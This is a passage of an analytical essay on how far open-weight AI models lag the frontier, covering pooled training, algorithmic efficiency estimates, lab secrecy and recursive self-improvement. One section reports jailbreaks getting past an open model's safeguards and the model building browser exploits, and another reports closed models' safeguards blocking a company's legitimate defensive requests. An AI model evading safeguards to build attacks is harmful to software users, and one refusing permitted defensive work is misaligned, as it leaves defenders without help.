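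The lag would grow quickly if the main suppliers stopped releasing open-weight models. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was six. Without any Kimi models, the lag would have doubled to six months if Ergo had been the next best. If Kimi releases had only stopped, users would still have had the published weights and would have kept using Kimi K3.1 Pro until the frontier had moved well beyond it.

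If every company stopped publishing model weights, the lag would grow by a month every month. After a year, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 15 months behind, and the gap on Epoch AI's index would have grown by about 14 points at the recent rate of progress. Users could narrow the gap somewhat by training the old model further for their own tasks. They could also still buy access to better models on terms set by the owners.

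### Training a model on pooled machines

Independent users could in principle avoid this dependence by combining their hardware. The main obstacle is sending data between machines. In ordinary training, each chip works on a different batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then average their results before starting the next step. For a model with 72 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one exchange is 144 GB. Sending that over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take more than three hours, and training takes many thousands of steps.

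Pooled training reduces the number and size of these exchanges. Each participant starts with the same model and trains it alone for, say, 100 steps. It then compares the result with the starting point and sends only the largest changes in compressed form. The participants average the changes, update their copies and start again. If compression cuts the 144 GB to 1%, each upload takes about two minutes and happens only once every 100 steps. The copies diverge between exchanges, so waiting too long makes training less efficient.

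In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used scattered machines to train INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters. It started from a model that Alibaba had already trained, so the project still depended on a large company. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, is a better test because its participants trained it from scratch, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

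6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 20 times as much compute, GPT-5 about 140 times and Grok 4 about 1,000 times. The actual gap to the frontier is probably larger, since GPT-5 and Grok 4 date from 2025.

Gamers own enough chips to close much of this gap in theory. If each RTX 5090 did 60 trillion useful operations a second, about 19,000 cards could supply the compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 100 days. But training takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software has to store more than the weights. A trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 GB, which is as much memory as 500 of these cards have. Those cards would have to exchange data constantly within every training step, and home connections are far too slow for that. Large pooled runs therefore rely on people who can contribute data-centre servers, and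 a hobbyist with one card can only help train much smaller models.

### Models that outsiders cannot run

All these lags are measured against closed models that customers can use, but laboratories also have models they haven't released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI gives this as another reason its estimate may be too low. If a laboratory used a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model six months behind the public frontier would be nine months behind the laboratory.

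In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that a model had produced. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but nobody outside OpenAI can give the model a new problem. Its index score, size and training compute are not public.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations that defend software, because the model could build sophisticated attacks by itself. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Within about five months, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic consider similarly capable of building attacks. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

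Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has long criticised open-weight releases, but Epoch AI's experiments support the main point. GLM-5.3 used published security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000, which an independent user could afford. The same approach failed against Chrome.

Safety limits can also leave a paying customer with less useful AI than someone running an open model. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, it asked closed frontier models to help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It instead used one of Z.ai's open GLM models, which was weaker but did the work.

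Anthropic needed a great deal of hardware to build Mythos Preview first. But if it had published the weights in April, outsiders with a suitable server could have run the same model immediately. They had to wait five months because Anthropic chose to restrict access. Hardware affected the length of the wait, which ended only when another company with thousands of chips had trained a comparable model.

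If the leading laboratories published the weights of their best models, the 8-point gap on Epoch AI's index would fall to zero for everyone able to run them. The large compute holders would keep only the advantages they have when others use the same weights, though they would probably be first to train the next model.

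## Who benefits from gains in efficiency

Better algorithms lower the cost of training every year. If the cost fell far enough, independent users could train capable models themselves instead of waiting for a company to publish one. But the owners of the most hardware use better algorithms too. Whether the gap between their models and those of independent users closes depends on who gains more from each improvement and how long its discoverer can keep it private.

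### Repeating an old result and reaching a new one

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean both catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to repeat an existing result. It is the algorithmic part of what Pilz and colleagues called the access effect. Frontier progress is how much more the leaders get from their largest training runs by using better methods.

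Catching up is usually easier than leading, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's answers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats progress as a single number but lists this as a weakness, because methods may reduce the computing needed for existing abilities faster than they produce new ones.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, despite using roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and the extra tokens made it more expensive for users to run, which offset some of the saving in training.

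### Why the estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. The fixed-budget model takes its 2.8-fold figure from this work. They measured only how well models predict text, so their estimate leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used test scores, which do reflect those stages, and estimated an efficiency gain of about 6-fold a year. It first measured how much capability rises with compute among models that share a training recipe, then attributed the rest of the rise at the frontier to better algorithms. Only three model families, all Meta's, had enough data. The Llama 2 models imply a gain of 4-fold a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20-fold. Compute made less difference among the Llama 3.1 models, so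 more of the past improvement was attributed to algorithms. The full range of estimates was 1- to 50-fold a year.

A more direct way to measure catch-up is to track the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score. For models released between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell about 16-fold a year based on the median across score levels, or almost 60-fold based on a weighted average.

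This method is very sensitive to unusual models. It picks the model trained with the least compute at each score level, so a single underestimate of training compute can determine the trend, and the results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. If the first model to reach a level used more compute than necessary, the next one also looks like a breakthrough. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week apart, and Claude probably needed far less compute, but algorithms had not become many times better in that week. Newer models may also do well because their developers tuned them to the tests, or because they reason for longer.

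Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the weighted average to 44-fold but doesn't change the median. Catch-up since 2023 has therefore probably been faster than 3-fold a year, though 60-fold looks too high.

These differences matter a great deal to someone with a small budget. If hardware prices stayed constant and only methods improved, the result of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's $18 million training run would cost $1,000 after:

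| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the run costs $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 years |
| 6-fold | 5.5 years |
| 16-fold | 3.5 years |
| 60-fold | 2.4 years |

The table assumes that methods improve as quickly for a $1,000 run as for an $18 million one, which may well be false.

### When an improvement helps large runs more

Suppose an independent user trains a model with 10^20 FLOP and a large developer trains one with 10^26, a million times as much. As in Pilz and colleagues' example, a new method that makes everyone's training ten times as efficient leaves that ratio unchanged.

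A method can instead change how quickly loss falls as compute rises. In the scaling law from the fixed-budget model, avoidable loss is 1070 × C^(−0.155). If a new method raised the exponent to 0.17, a run of C FLOP would do as well as an old-method run of C^(0.17 ÷ 0.155) FLOP. The gain in efficiency is:

C^(0.17 ÷ 0.155) ÷ C = C^0.097

That is about 86-fold for the user and 330-fold for the developer, whose advantage in effective compute grows from a million to 3.8 million.

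| | User's avoidable loss | Developer's avoidable loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 8.5 |
| Ten times as efficient for everyone | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 8.5 |
| Exponent of 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 10.5 |

Either improvement shrinks the difference in loss between the two models, because both move closer to the minimum possible loss. The ratio of their avoidable losses grows only when the exponent changes. If errors per step fall in proportion to avoidable loss, the developer's model could complete tasks 8.5 times as long as the user's before the exponent changed and 10.5 times as long afterward.

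The user still gains a lot in this example because the old and new curves meet at 1 FLOP, so the new method is better for a run of any realistic size. If the curves met at 10^22 FLOP, the new method would make the developer's run 2.4 times as efficient but the user's 36% less efficient. Someone who tested the method only in small runs would probably discard it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, raises the possibility that some methods look useless until someone tries them at great expense. The organisations with the most compute would then find those methods first, even if everyone had the same ideas.

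### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues removed efficiency improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements overlap, so the measured gain from all of them together was only 7.9-fold.

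They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. To reach an easy target for loss, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these curves to the size of notable training runs in 2023 gives the following gains:

| Improvement | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
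| Switching from the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| Dividing compute between model size and data in the Chinchilla proportions | 3.7-fold |
| The other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

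Growth in compute can therefore look like the discovery of new methods. If a developer trained the same kind of transformer with more compute each year, its algorithms would seem to become 63% more efficient annually when measured against an LSTM, even though only the size of its training runs had changed. A user whose compute budget stayed the same would get none of that gain.

The comparison relies on a long extrapolation from small models, and it may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers but have rarely tried to train large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the measured gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the total gain. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues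 estimated. Better training data may explain some of that difference.

### Do the best methods stay secret?

Google's researchers published both the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio of training data to model size. Anyone could use them, but large developers gained the most. Keeping such findings secret would give those developers a further advantage.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this advantage with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They started from each model's score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, and converted it to log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), so that a gain near 100% counts for more than the same gain near 50%. They then fitted:

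log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + company + remainder

The period term captures methods that spread through the whole industry. The company term captures whatever makes one developer's models better than others trained at the same time with the same compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

They used the formula to explain the rise in the best score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also applied it to the drop in the size of the smallest model by a major developer that could score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

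| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, greater compute accounts for more than all of the improvement. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and used it less efficiently than other OpenAI models did. Among small models, the improvement comes from efficiency instead. Minitron scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared and private methods contributed about equally to that gain in efficiency.

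Private methods mattered most for the small, cheap models that independent users can run. Nvidia published Minitron's weights, so anyone who downloads them benefits from Nvidia's methods without knowing what they are. But the secrecy hurts anyone who wants to train a model from scratch.

But the company term is an imperfect measure of secrets. Mertens and colleagues include the use of teacher models in it, so a model distilled from a much larger one looks efficient even if training the teacher took a great deal of compute. That may help explain why the estimates put Microsoft and Nvidia at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, but DeepSeek, known for doing a lot with limited hardware, at only 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from those for small developers, and they rely on outsiders' guesses about training compute. The study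 also excludes reasoning models, so it can't show how much secrecy matters in the reinforcement learning that now makes up much of frontier training.

Models from the same company can also differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If a company had a reliable secret method, its models should differ much less.

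Many methods do spread between developers. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year, although nearly all of that reduction came by mid-2024. DeepSeek has published papers on how it trained its models, researchers take what they know to new employers, and distillation lets a follower copy some of the results without learning the method.

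If competitors learn a laboratory's methods after a fixed delay, secrecy gives it a roughly constant lead. Suppose a laboratory's discoveries make it three times as efficient each year, and competitors learn each one after eight months. The laboratory is then always eight months ahead, which makes it about 2.1 times (3^(8÷12)) as efficient as its competitors. For the lead to grow, the laboratory would have to improve at an increasing rate or keep its discoveries secret for longer.

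### AI that does AI research

More compute may help a laboratory make discoveries faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training of models it released, and most of the rest for experiments. If AI systems can also do the research, a laboratory can use its chips to run more AI researchers.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

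An independent user could not run anything close to 30,000 agents on one server. But the 26% figure comes from Anthropic's own model. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

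Even if the figure is accurate, it measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If all tasks took equally long and had to be done one after another, finishing 26% of them instantly would make the project only 35% faster.

Staff estimates of the effect on speed are higher. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and Anthropic reported a gain of roughly 4-fold in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the size of these gains is hard to interpret, but the upward trend is clear.

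### How strong the feedback is

Better AI speeds up research, research improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers calculated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. The condition is:

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

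Each term is a ratio of percentage changes. The return to research is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. The last term is 6.5, based on an estimate that a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

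Their rough estimate is 9%, based on what engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. The loop's strength is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. If a laboratory increased its research effort by 10%, its algorithms would eventually become about 10% more efficient. The better AI would then add the equivalent of another 6% of research effort, then 3%, then 2%, and the total gain would level off at about 24%. If the loop's strength were above the threshold of 1, each round would be larger than the last.

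On these numbers, the feedback already makes a large laboratory's research more productive but isn't strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they think the 9% has been rising. But the return to research may now be below 1. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than algorithms improve, the threshold is higher than 15%.

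The loop can also weaken as it runs. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If AI improves only one of two processes that each use half the compute, it can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, as when it speeds up the software that runs a model. Checking a new model design takes more compute. If the design's benefits appear only in large training runs, thousands of AI researchers could still have to wait for chips.

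That bottleneck would slow the leaders, but it would hurt independent users much more. A user with an open-weight model can ask it for research ideas as easily as a laboratory can, but cannot test most of them at scale.

### Evidence that would show a lead feeding on itself

Faster progress across the whole industry would not be enough to lengthen the lag between leaders and followers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the frontier began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024. Yet open-weight models still lagged by only about three months on average up to October 2025, so followers accelerated too.

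In simulations, the same method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also gave a false positive in 38% of the simulations that had no acceleration.

A laboratory's lead would compound only if its existing AI and compute let it improve its methods faster than its competitors year after year. If its algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year while everyone else's became 3 times as efficient, its efficiency advantage would double annually. If they had started out equal, after five years it would get 32 times as much from each chip as its competitors.

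To outsiders, this would look like a steadily growing lag, measured in months, for open-weight models. But export controls, better defences against distillation or a company's decision to stop publishing could also lengthen the lag. To distinguish these causes, outsiders would need annual figures from the laboratories on how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability, and the same figures from open-weight developers for comparison.

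They would also need to know how far compute limits research. A randomised trial could test this by giving some teams more researchers and others more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues recognise that it would be expensive. As the cheapest alternative, they suggest a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve little, free AI researchers would be worth much less to anyone without many chips for experiments.
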